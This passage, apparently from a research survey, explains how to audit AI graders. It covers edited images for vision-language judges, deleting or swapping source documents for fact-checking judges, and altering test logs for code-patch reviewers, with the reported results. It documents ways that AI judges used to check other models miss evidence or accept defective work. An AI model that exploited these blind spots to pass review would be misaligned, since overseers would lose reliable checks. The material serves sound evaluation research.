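| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.38 | –0.02 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
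| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.51 | –0.05 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

(The table gives no missed-edit rates for HallusionBench because its yes-or-no answers break assumption 3.)

The detection rate was higher than the grounding score in all 18 combinations, by 0.32 on average, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 17 of them. In the other 18 combinations, the two were equal three times, and the grounding score was higher once, for Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista's 16 cases. That difference could easily be due to chance.

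General instability explains little of this difference. On average, the edits changed 41% of verdicts and the re-encoding changed 3.8%. (The researchers also checked for reactions to traces of the editing tool, although their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this check covered Gemini 3.5 Flash.)

Khanbayov and Kurban report a median missed-edit rate of 0.31 for the 18 main combinations, and conclude that the typical judge acts on barely half of the edits it could otherwise read. But half of these combinations come from HallusionBench. On ChartQA alone, the median rate is 0.15, and the typical judge acts on about 60% of such edits. The true rate could be even lower after accounting for guessing. For example, if InternVL3 had a blind rate of 50% on ChartQA, its missed-edit rate would fall from 0.37 to 0.03.

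Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers audited in August 2026, had the highest average score across the four datasets, at 0.70. VisualPRM-8B, a small reward model trained to check visual reasoning, came second with 0.57. In these averages, the 16 MathVista cases count as much as the 104 from HallusionBench. On the two larger datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.58.

Most of the other judges were at least a generation older than the leading models, and newer models may miss fewer edits. In *VisualFLIP*, GPT-4o gave the same answer to both images in 50.6% of the pairs where it got at least one right. The figure was 7.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.8% for GPT-5.5. However, these models were answering questions rather than grading responses.

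### The six false alarms

Khanbayov and Kurban counted any score below 0.20 as low and any detection rate above 50% as evidence that the judge wasn't blind. Six combinations met both conditions:

| Judge | Dataset | Cases | Detection rate | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ScienceQA | 22 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| InternVL3-8B | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
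| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| InternVL3-8B | MathVista | 16 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ChartQA | 100 | 0.51 | –0.05 |

The researchers describe all six as certified, but only the first two detection rates are clearly above 50% given the number of cases. A blind judge could have reached the other four by chance. Some of these judges may have a blind rate well below 50% because they often score both responses equally, so comparing each judge with its own blind rate might confirm more of the six.

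Llama-3.2-Vision scored the correct response higher in all 22 of the map cases, so it was almost certainly reading the maps. But none of its verdicts on the planted error changed after the edits. An auditor who had only the grounding score of 0.00 would have concluded that the model ignored the images.

By the formula, Llama missed every edit. That is probably wrong, because the edits did lower its average score, though rarely by enough to change a verdict. (The paper doesn't say which response this average is for. A fall makes sense for the correct response, which the edit makes false, but would be the wrong reaction to the planted error, which the edit makes true.)

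This problem could also affect the other judges, which all scored one response at a time. A score of 8 for the correct response and 7 for the planted error can count as a detection, but a rise from 7 to 8 after the edit doesn't change the verdict if the pass mark is 5. The detection rate therefore includes smaller score differences than the flip rate, and some of the "missed" edits may have changed the score without changing the verdict. An auditor can avoid this by applying the same rule to both measurements, such as counting an edit as registered whenever it raises the score by more than the re-encoding does.

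### Edits that the grader sees but doesn't act on

A grader can miss an edit because it didn't detect the changed detail, or because it detected the detail but kept the same verdict anyway. The missed-edit rate includes both failures, but they need different remedies, since better vision won't help a grader that already detects the detail.

Park and colleagues separated failures to see from failures to use what was seen by asking the judge a direct question about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct response in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of all comparisons, it failed and also got the direct question wrong. In 16.4%, it failed despite answering the direct question correctly, so about half of its errors were not failures to see. Training on examples with planted visual errors can reduce both kinds of error. After such training, the error rate of another 7B judge, Flex-Judge,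 fell from 23.5% to 14.3%.

Studies of question-answering models also find that the model's internal activity often contains information about the edit. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of images, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited images, and it kept its original answer in 131 of the 138 cases. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict the count from the model's internal activity. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a classifier at some intermediate layer had favored the correct one.

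*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. In most of the ten models tested, the internal trace of the color was about as strong when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue".

Asking the grader to look again may help if the request comes in a new message. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about one image, replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer, and had them continue from a sentence such as "let me check the image again". The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B was right 34.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% when it saw the new image without the old reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 85.4% when the user asked it to check again in a new message.

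GroundJudge puts the grader in a related position, because the response may describe a different image from the one the grader is given. But the response isn't the grader's own reasoning, so the effect may be weaker. An auditor could run the grader on the same cases with and without an instruction to examine the image first. If adding it raises the flip rate under the edit but not under the control, the grader can detect at least some of the edits it missed without the instruction.

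If graders miss edits mainly because the changes are hard to see, larger edits should change more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on 511 edited charts with four open-weight judges. For three of them, the flip rate did not rise with the size of the change. Llama-3.2-Vision showed a statistically significant trend, but its results varied by less than 0.03 across all sizes.

In *VisualFLIP*, models did repeat their old answer less often after larger edits, as expected. Its larger edits changed more elements of the image, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban changed the value of a single bar. If a chart prints the value above each bar, a large change may be no easier to read than a small one. The null result leaves open why edits fail, but it doesn't affect the missed-edit formula, which doesn't depend on the reason.

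### Where the assumptions fail

Assumption 3 can't hold when a detail has only two possible values, as in HallusionBench and MathVista. A grader that misreads a "no" must read it as "yes", which is the planted claim. Suppose a grader reads 70% of the original images correctly and, independently, 70% of the edited ones. Its verdict changes when it reads both correctly (49% of cases) or misreads both (9%). The flip rate is therefore 58%, and the formula gives a missed-edit rate of 0.12, even though the edited images are no harder to read. The 9% are changes in the wrong direction, but the grounding score counts them as successes.

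On MathVista, the judges also violated assumption 2. Three of the four judges that the researchers examined gave correct responses about 7 to 9 points out of 10 when they ended in "yes", but only about 3 to 5 when they ended in "no". When the right answer is "no", such a judge may score the planted "yes" higher even if it reads the chart correctly.

A grader's stored knowledge can raise its detection rate even if it doesn't use the image. For example, it can reject "the rabbit has four ears" because it knows that rabbits have two. If it still rejects that claim when the image has been edited to show a rabbit with four ears, it will have a high detection rate but a low grounding score. The false-alarm rule would pass this grader even if it never used the image.

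In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to count parts of familiar things in 554 pairs of original and edited images. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the originals and 49.5% on the edited images, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on edited images, the models gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the originals and 47.5% on the edited images, so recent models have this problem too, at least with their reasoning mode switched off.

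An auditor can keep a grader from relying on stored knowledge instead of the image by choosing details that have no usual value, such as the number of bicycles a particular shop rented out in June. Running the grader on the text alone will reveal many of the remaining cases, because a grader that recognizes the error from stored knowledge will also detect it without the image.

Khanbayov and Kurban derived their theorem after seeing the pattern, so the only independent test of it is Qwen3-VL-8B, a new judge for which they made a prediction in advance. Its detection rate and grounding score were 0.21 and 0.04 on ChartQA, 0.45 and 0.31 on HallusionBench, 0.38 and 0.00 on MathVista, and 0.73 and 0.36 on ScienceQA.

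The detection rate was higher than the grounding score each time, as predicted, but the prediction was easy to satisfy. A blind grader that guesses from the wording would also fit it, with a detection rate of up to 50% and a grounding score of about zero. A harder test would be to predict the missed-edit rate itself, then compare it with the grader's answers to direct questions about what each image shows. Khanbayov and Kurban asked four of the original judges such questions. The largest disagreement with their assumptions was 0.86, for Llama-3.2-Vision on the maps.

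## Removing source documents, whole or passage by passage

An answer key states the answer, but a grader given a source document has to find the relevant part itself. That part may be one sentence in a long article, and the article may repeat it elsewhere. An auditor can remove the whole document to see whether the verdicts depend on it, or delete single passages to see which ones affect the verdicts.

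### Removing the whole document

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by researchers at a company called Hosho, describes a case in which someone asked an AI system what a second-floor addition to a house usually costs. The system looked up three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three runs. When the researchers added the passages, the judge objected because the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer sounds careful, and nothing in its wording reveals the mistake.

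The researchers also asked three judges whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was far less accurate without the document than Gemini was with it.

The document didn't help equally on every task. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

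| Task | Balanced accuracy without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from 11 datasets | 0.575 | 0.795 |
| Sentences in news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Short answers to questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the judge could not use such long documents, but the documents may also have changed many verdicts, with the improvements and mistakes cancelling out. In translation, seeing the English original lowered the share of errors that Gemini found, by 7 points for German translations and 11 points for Russian ones.

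### From an average gain to single verdicts

As with images, a gain in accuracy doesn't show which verdicts depended on the evidence. Gemini's 22-point gain on the 1,100 claims is consistent with any flip rate from 22% to 63%. If a verdict was right both with and without the document, the judge may have checked the claim against the document when it had it, or it may have accepted the claim as plausible without checking.

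The gain also depends on what else the grader has. For the news summaries, the researchers tested Gemini with and without a human-written reference summary:

| | Without a reference summary | With a reference summary |
|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 0.565 | 0.552 |
| With the article | 0.769 | 0.618 |

Removing the article lowers balanced accuracy by 0.204 when the judge has no reference summary, but by only 0.066 when it has one. The judge seems to have relied mainly on the reference when it had both, and it flagged correct sentences that the reference didn't cover. An auditor should therefore run the removal test with the other material the grader normally receives.

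*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tests two open-weight models on 300 real-world claims, first with evidence that fact-checkers collected and then with passages on similar topics that belonged to other claims. Individual verdicts can therefore be compared between the two conditions. The models could answer "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence", which count as definite verdicts, or "not enough information".

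| Model | Definite verdicts with the right evidence | With unrelated passages | Same definite verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 43 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 21 | 17 |

The smaller model changed or withdrew 84% of its definite verdicts when it lost the evidence, and the larger one 88%. This is strong evidence of use, even allowing for noise. (When the researchers only reordered the passages and took a majority vote over five readings, the smaller model's verdict went from right to wrong or the reverse on 8% of the claims.)

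Most of the definite verdicts the models gave without the evidence were correct, 27 of 43 for the smaller model and 17 of 21 for the larger. The correct verdicts may have come from the models' training, or some of the unrelated passages may have been relevant after all. But a definite verdict can also come from a misreading. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned "a prank website called React 365". When the smaller model filled every role in a multi-step version of the test, it treated this passage as refuting the claim.

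### Supplying the wrong document

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also includes a swap test, in which the judge received a source of the same length that belonged to another answer. The researchers measured the share of known errors the judge found and counted its false complaints about answers without errors.

| What the judge saw | Known errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
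| No source | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| Right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The judge found more of the errors with the wrong source than with no source, even though the wrong source contained no information about them. It flagged more of the text, and some of the extra passages it flagged happened to contain real errors. An auditor who measured only the share of errors found might conclude that the wrong document had helped.

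The extra false complaints do harm in a working system, for example when a search tool retrieves the wrong page. But they are fairly reassuring evidence that the judge uses the document it is given. If the instructions count unsupported statements as errors, a judge that compares the answer with an unrelated document should complain about nearly everything.

Irrelevant material interferes much less with finding errors when the right source is also there. With ten irrelevant documents added, the judge still found 87.3% of the errors.

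### Keeping a tenth of the document

Long documents take a lot of computation to process, so the researchers tested how much of the source the judge needed. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three most similar sentences in the source. These made up 11% of the source on average. They then ran the judge on 166 answers with the whole source, with only the selected sentences, and with only the remaining sentences.

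| Part of the source | Known errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The selected 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The other 89% | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with all of it |

With 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. The researchers had predicted that it would also make no more false complaints, but these rose from 3.36 to 3.73, so the test failed by that standard. However, only 33 of the answers were free of errors, so the increase may well be noise.

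The last row is harder to interpret because the judge still found 87% of the errors without the source sentences closest to the claims. The rest of the source may have repeated or implied the same facts. Or the judge may have no longer found support for many statements and flagged them all, as it did with the wrong source. The rise in false complaints favors the second explanation, but both could be true.

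The error counts in this test and in the swap test are also somewhat doubtful. The judge described errors in its own words, and a small language model decided whether each description matched a known error. By this method, the judge found 91% of the errors in a larger set of answers with the source and 65% without it. A stricter method, which checked whether the text the judge quoted overlapped with an error, gave 92% with the source and 95% without it, because the judge without the source quoted so much of each answer that its quotes usually included part of an error. The results on the 1,100 claims avoid this problem, since the judges only had to say whether each claim was supported.

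The researchers wrote down 83 predictions before running their tests. Of the 81 they tested, 49 missed the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify when they were written. The predicted gap between judges with and without the source held up, but most of the numerical predictions they derived from their theory failed.

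### Deleting the sentences that the grader cites

In the test with 11% of the source, the researchers chose which sentences to remove by their similarity to the claims. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, let the grader choose instead. Their procedure, *Fact-Ablated Evaluation*, works as follows:

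1. Give the grader a claim and a document. The grader returns "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and lists the sentences it relied on.
2. Delete those sentences from the document.
3. Ask for a new verdict on the same claim, again with a list of sentences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds of deletion.

For example, the claim might be that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. The grader answers "support" and cites the first sentence of an article about the band. If no other sentence supports the claim, a grader that relies on the document should answer "not enough information" once that sentence is removed. But models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence, or none at all.

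Deng and colleagues use only claims whose original label is "support" or "refute". They measure accuracy against that label in every round, so accuracy should fall to zero once the support is gone. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each round, the three metrics are:

Immediate Sensitivity = 1 – a₁ / a₀

End-State Retention = 1 – a₄ / a₀

Ideal Offset = 1 – (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

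Higher scores are better on all three metrics, which makes two of the names misleading. A higher End-State Retention means the grader retained *less* of its accuracy, and a higher Ideal Offset means it was *closer* to the ideal.

Llama-3.1-8B started at 83.08% accuracy on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles. Its Immediate Sensitivity was 43.79%, so it kept 56.21% of that accuracy after the first round. This makes a₁ 0.5621 × 83.08%, or 46.7%. Its End-State Retention was 67.85%, so a₄ is 0.3215 × 83.08%, or 26.7%. Its Ideal Offset was 62.83%, so its accuracy averaged 37.17% over the four rounds.

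The same calculation for the other models gives these accuracies on FEVER:

| Model | Before deletion | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |

All four are small or older models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

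Unlike the other two metrics, Ideal Offset doesn't adjust for starting accuracy, so it gives better scores to graders that were often wrong to begin with. A grader that ignores the deletions and never changes a verdict has an Ideal Offset of 50% if it starts at 50% accuracy, but only 10% if it starts at 90%.

The metrics also count any loss of a correct verdict as good behavior. If the grader switches from "support" to "refute" when its evidence is removed, the switch lowers a₁ and so raises Immediate Sensitivity, even though nothing in the document justifies the new verdict. Deng and colleagues found the highest rate of such switches, 2.98%, for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of scientific claims. The same model's rate on FEVER was 1%, which would have raised its Immediate Sensitivity there by only about one point if all the switches happened in the first round.

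### When a verdict should survive

Take the earlier example of a refund policy with its 30-day limit in both the summary and a table. A grader has to check the claim that customers have 30 days to return an item, and it cites only the summary. After the first deletion the table still supports the claim, so "support" is still the right verdict:

| What remains of the policy | Right verdict |
|---|---|
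| The summary and the table | Support |
| The table | Support |
| Neither | Not enough information |

Redundancy of this kind lowers the scores of graders that made no mistakes. If a perfect grader checks 100 claims and 30 of them have a second supporting sentence that it didn't cite, its Immediate Sensitivity is 70%. A less careful grader that cites half the document would score higher, because deleting the cited passages would leave it with less evidence.

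The later rounds help to separate redundancy from stored knowledge. A verdict that depends on repeated evidence should disappear once the grader has cited every copy and each has been removed, but one based on stored knowledge can survive all four rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still got 20% of the claims right after one round but only about 1% after four, which fits redundancy. Llama's 27% after four rounds is harder to explain by redundancy. However, each round also shortens the document, and some graders may abstain simply because so little text is left.

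Deng and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that current models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. Three of the four models lost more than half their accuracy after one round, and Llama lost more than half by the fourth. A model that falls back on its stored knowledge after a deletion may still have used the document while the relevant sentence was there. To find out which a model relies on more, the auditor has to give it a document that contradicts its stored knowledge, as with the swapped answer keys.

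A verdict can also stay the same after the cited sentence is deleted because the grader cited the wrong sentence and the real support is still in the document. If the grader cites a sentence number that doesn't exist, nothing is deleted.

Evidence labels don't solve the problem, because they are usually incomplete. In FEVER, the labeled evidence for 87% of the claims is a single sentence, but annotators only had to find enough evidence to settle the claim, not every relevant sentence. A model trained on such labels tends to cite only one sentence even when either of two would settle the claim. Deleting the cited sentence then leaves the other in place, which lowers the model's score.

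Deng and colleagues' results indicate the size of this effect. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the original labels and another on fuller labels. On a set of climate claims, the second copy cited 64% of the labeled evidence, compared with 33% for the first, and its Immediate Sensitivity was 7.7%, compared with 3.9%. On the scientific claims, Immediate Sensitivity rose from 9.8% to 14.4%. More complete citations therefore raised Immediate Sensitivity by only 4 or 5 points.

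The most reliable check is to have people read what remains after the deletion. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences or phrases from evidence and asked people whether what remained was enough to decide the claim. The models they tested, which are much older than today's, detected only 21% of the cases where an important adverb was missing and 63% of those where part of a date was missing. This approach also works for deletions smaller than a sentence. Removing "1.3 million" from a sentence about a band's sales may leave it fluent but useless for checking a claim about the number sold.

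Evidence that researchers choose because it seems insufficient can still settle a claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, reviewed 250 scientific claims paired with related text that was supposed to leave them undecided. In 10.8% of cases, the text did settle the claim, or the case was ambiguous or invalid. The figure was 3.3% in another 122 cases, where the evidence changed but either the claim or the source document stayed the same.

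If reviewing every deletion is too expensive, the auditor can review a sample and report the results only for claims where no support remained. It also helps to delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a harmless control. Where two passages support the same claim, the auditor should delete them separately and together, because deleting either one alone may have no effect. (Shapley values extend this idea to many passages.)

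### Training a grader to abstain

Deng and colleagues also propose a training method called *REAL* (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). For each claim, the model learns to give the right verdict and cite the evidence when it receives the full document, and to answer "not enough information" when the labeled evidence is missing. To make the labels more complete, the researchers had three other models look for supporting sentences and added those that a majority found.

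They compared REAL with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the full documents. Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B and used claims from FEVER.

| Measure on FEVER | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before deletion | 96.18% | 95.66% |
| Immediate Sensitivity | 10.75% | 99.06% |
| Accuracy after one round | 85.8% | 0.9% |

The ordinary model would do slightly better on an accuracy test, but it hardly reacts when its evidence is removed. Incomplete citations can't explain the difference, because a copy trained on the fuller labels without REAL's deletions cited slightly more of the labeled evidence than the REAL model did, yet its Immediate Sensitivity was only 10.80%.

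However, the comparison exaggerates how much REAL improved the use of evidence. The researchers excluded all claims originally labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model only two answers, "support" and "refute". The model may have kept its verdicts after the deletions because it had learned to always choose one of these, rather than because it relied on stored knowledge. A fairer baseline would also be trained on some "not enough information" examples.

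REAL also trained the model on nearly the same kind of deletion that the test uses. In training, the researchers deleted the labeled evidence, and in the test they deleted the sentences the model cited, which were often the same sentences. An Immediate Sensitivity of 99% therefore shows that the model learned to abstain after such deletions. It may have learned to judge whether the remaining text is sufficient, or only to recognize documents missing their most relevant sentence.

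Qiu and colleagues show how narrow this kind of learning can be. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a set of claims in which every example of insufficient evidence was a placeholder saying there was no evidence. They used an F1 score to measure how well the model recognized insufficient evidence. The score has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The model scored 1.000 on placeholders but 0.054 on related text that didn't settle the claim, down from 0.793 before the training. When they trained it on five kinds of insufficient evidence instead, it scored 0.955 on placeholders and 0.817 on related text.

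REAL's training examples are harder than placeholders because the rest of the document stays in place, so what the model learns from them may transfer better. The model also did well on three datasets from outside its training, with an Immediate Sensitivity of 92% to 96%. But those tests changed only the subject of the claims and used the same method of deletion as the training.

Some results suggest that REAL makes a model too cautious. On FEVER, the REAL model cited 86% of the labeled evidence, so 14% remained in the documents after the first round. The model then gave the right verdict on fewer than 1% of the claims. Some of the remaining sentences may not have been enough by themselves, but others probably were. On the climate claims, REAL's accuracy with the full evidence was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

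An auditor could test the REAL model by replacing the supporting sentence instead of deleting it. If the article about Queen stated that the band had formed in Manchester, a model that had learned to read the evidence should answer "refute", while one that had only learned to abstain when the expected sentence was missing might answer "not enough information". A second test could delete one of two supporting sentences to see whether the model still accepts the claim based on the other.

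## Code graders: withholding or changing test results

A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands. It usually returns a *patch*, which is a set of changes to existing code. A grader deciding whether to accept the patch may also receive the task, the program's output, a log of test results, and the agent's summary of its work. The patch and the summary are the response. The output and the log are evidence if someone other than the agent produced them. If the agent reports its own test results, the grader has only the agent's claim that they are accurate.

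*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for Django, a Python web framework. The task, django-11905, was to make a search filter accept only True and False. The agent added a check that rejected any value "not in (True, False)". This looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted 1. The patch failed the project's official test for this case.

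### Four versions of the log

In a matched test, the auditor keeps the task, patch and instructions the same and changes only the log. As with images, the test needs both correct and faulty responses.

| Log | Right verdict on a correct patch | Right verdict on the faulty Django patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept, or "uncertain" | Reject, or "uncertain" |
| True log | Accept | Reject |
| Log from a patch for another task | Same as with no log | Same as with no log |
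| Reversed log | Reject, if the log decides | Accept, if the log decides |

The unrelated log has to come from another task. A log from a different patch for the same task would have matching test names, so the grader couldn't tell that it was wrong.

The same failure may appear in a log beside the test's name, in an error message and in the final count, so an auditor changing the result has to edit all three. If the agent's summary also contains the result, withholding the log leaves that copy in place.

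A harmless control could change the log's timestamps or the order of the tests. Code graders can be very sensitive to irrelevant text. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a note that one answer had "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests from 77% to 63%.

### When the log and the code disagree

Unlike a redrawn bar chart, a log with reversed test results is false, because the code and the tests determine what the log should contain. A grader that works through the code might notice the contradiction and reasonably distrust the log. The auditor can avoid this by changing code that the grader doesn't see, such as a function that the patch calls, so that the test really fails.

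The grader should follow the test log if its instructions define a correct patch as one that passes the tests. If the instructions ask whether the patch solves the problem, whether the grader should follow the log depends on what the log shows.

A grader should usually give more weight to a relevant test failure than to code that looks right, because running a program can expose mistakes that a reader misses. But some failures have nothing to do with the patch. In one of Guo and colleagues' checks, an unrelated execution error led a reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. Tests can also require more than the task does. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a model loosened such tests to allow other reasonable fixes, and some patches that had failed then passed.

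A pass is weaker evidence because tests cover only some of what a program should do. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests were wrong.

Graders often accept wrong patches that pass the tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 Django patches that had all passed the benchmark's tests. According to stricter tests and a check of the labels, 55 were wrong, though for 32 of those the task may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. The models could run code, but at every effort setting they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The lead author's company makes a tool that reviews patches. A grader that finds a real defect should reject the patch even if every test in the log passed.

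### The same reviewers with different evidence

Guo and colleagues recorded GPT-5.4 working on 154 tasks from ten Python projects. Official tests that GPT-5.4 never saw determined which of its patches were correct. Six older or smaller models then reviewed the patches and answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided.

Reviewers given only the task and the patch accepted nearly everything. On a first set of 32 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches that left out required behavior, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects. Even with the full record of the agent's work, Qwen-2.5-32B caught only 17% of the omissions.

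The researchers also tried *structured evidence*, in which software organized the changed code, the requirements and a list of unchecked warnings about possible problems. Finally, they supplied the official test results, with or without those warnings. They used the first 32 tasks to choose the better format for each reviewer, then tested it on the other 122, which had 90 defective patches and 32 acceptable ones.

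| Reviewer | Structured evidence: defective patches rejected | Acceptable patches rejected | Official results: defective patches rejected | Acceptable patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

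(Reviewers accepted some of the remaining defective patches and marked others "uncertain", so the false acceptance rate is at most 100% minus the share rejected. For Llama with official results, it is at most 2%.)

With structured evidence, the reviewers rejected acceptable patches almost as often as defective ones. Llama rejected about 87 of the 122 patches, and 63 of those (72%) were defective. Because 74% of all the patches were defective, Llama's rejections did not help identify defective patches.

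The official test results must have changed at least 48 of GPT-4.1's 122 verdicts. It went from rejecting about 20 acceptable patches to rejecting none, and from catching about 62 defective ones to catching all 90.

Reviewers could have earned the perfect scores by copying the results from the log, because the labels came from the same official tests. The study is therefore a good test of whether reviewers use a log, but not of whether they can review code.

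For four of the six reviewers, including GPT-4.1, the best format both added the test results and removed the unchecked warnings, so some of the drop in false rejections may come from removing the warnings. Every log was true, so the results don't show what the reviewers would do if the log contradicted the code.

### A right verdict for a poor reason

Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the faulty Django patch with four kinds of evidence. All five votes agreed each time.

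| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Patch alone | Accept |
| Structured evidence | Reject |
| Official results without warnings | Reject |
| Official results with warnings | Reject |

Only the first verdict is wrong, so in this case structured evidence looks as good as the official results. The structured evidence included a real clue, a note that the patch's check for True and False could behave surprisingly with 0 and 1. It also included warnings that the patch changed test files and that the agent's own tests had never run, but either can be true of a correct patch.

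Across all 154 tasks, the same reviewer rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches when it had structured evidence, so it would probably have rejected the Django patch with or without the clue. It rejected none of the acceptable patches when it had the official results and no warnings.

The Django verdict alone can't show whether the clue mattered. An auditor could delete the clue and keep the general warnings. If the reviewer still rejects the patch, the warnings were enough. The auditor could also attach the same warnings to a correct patch, to see whether they lead to a false rejection.

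### When a grader misreads the log

A grader can misread even a clear log. In another part of the study, Llama rejected 10 of 61 correct patches although the evidence stated that the official tests had passed. In one case, Llama reported a failure in all five of its votes, and in four of them it quoted the line that showed a pass. The task description described in detail how the program failed before the patch, and Llama seems to have confused this with the test results.

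Qwen-2.5-72B did this more often. Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its votes against acceptable patches and found that 173 contradicted the evidence the model cited. Telling the model that the official results were decisive did not fix the problem.

Such a grader may reject a patch whether it is given the true log or the reversed one, so a matched test can make it look as if it ignores the log. As with images, asking the grader directly, "Did the official tests pass?", can show whether it misread the log or read it correctly and didn't act on it. When a test result settles the matter, Guo and colleagues recommend applying it with ordinary code instead of asking a model to read it again.

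### Tests written for the review

Official tests are rarely available for new code, so the researchers also had a model write a test for each patch. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code, which showed that it checked for something that code lacked. If no automatic check was conclusive, Llama-3.1-8B reviewed the patch.

This system rejected 76% of defective patches and 66% of acceptable ones. Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections. It had received 85 of the 121 patches without a result from an automatic check.

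The generated tests weren't very informative either. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were defective, compared with 74% of all patches. Of those that passed, 30% were correct, compared with 26% of all patches. These figures are rough because they come from at most 36 patches.

### Telling judges that all tests passed

In *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?*, Zhan and colleagues (2026) told two judges that all tests had passed. This had no significant effect on the judges' verdicts. Farrag (2026) reports this result in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a replication of an earlier study of code review.

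The result doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues'. Their reviewers could use the test log to tell defective patches from acceptable ones, because it showed a failure for the defective patches and a pass for the others. A statement that all tests passed doesn't help a judge do this when it is attached to every patch. If the patches really had all passed, a judge looking for the remaining defects would be right to give the statement little weight.

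Farrag tested a more specific kind of evidence. In November 2026, six models reviewed short Python and Java programs, explained any fault and proposed a fix. In one condition, they also saw the value the program returned for each example in the task description, the expected value, and whether the two matched.

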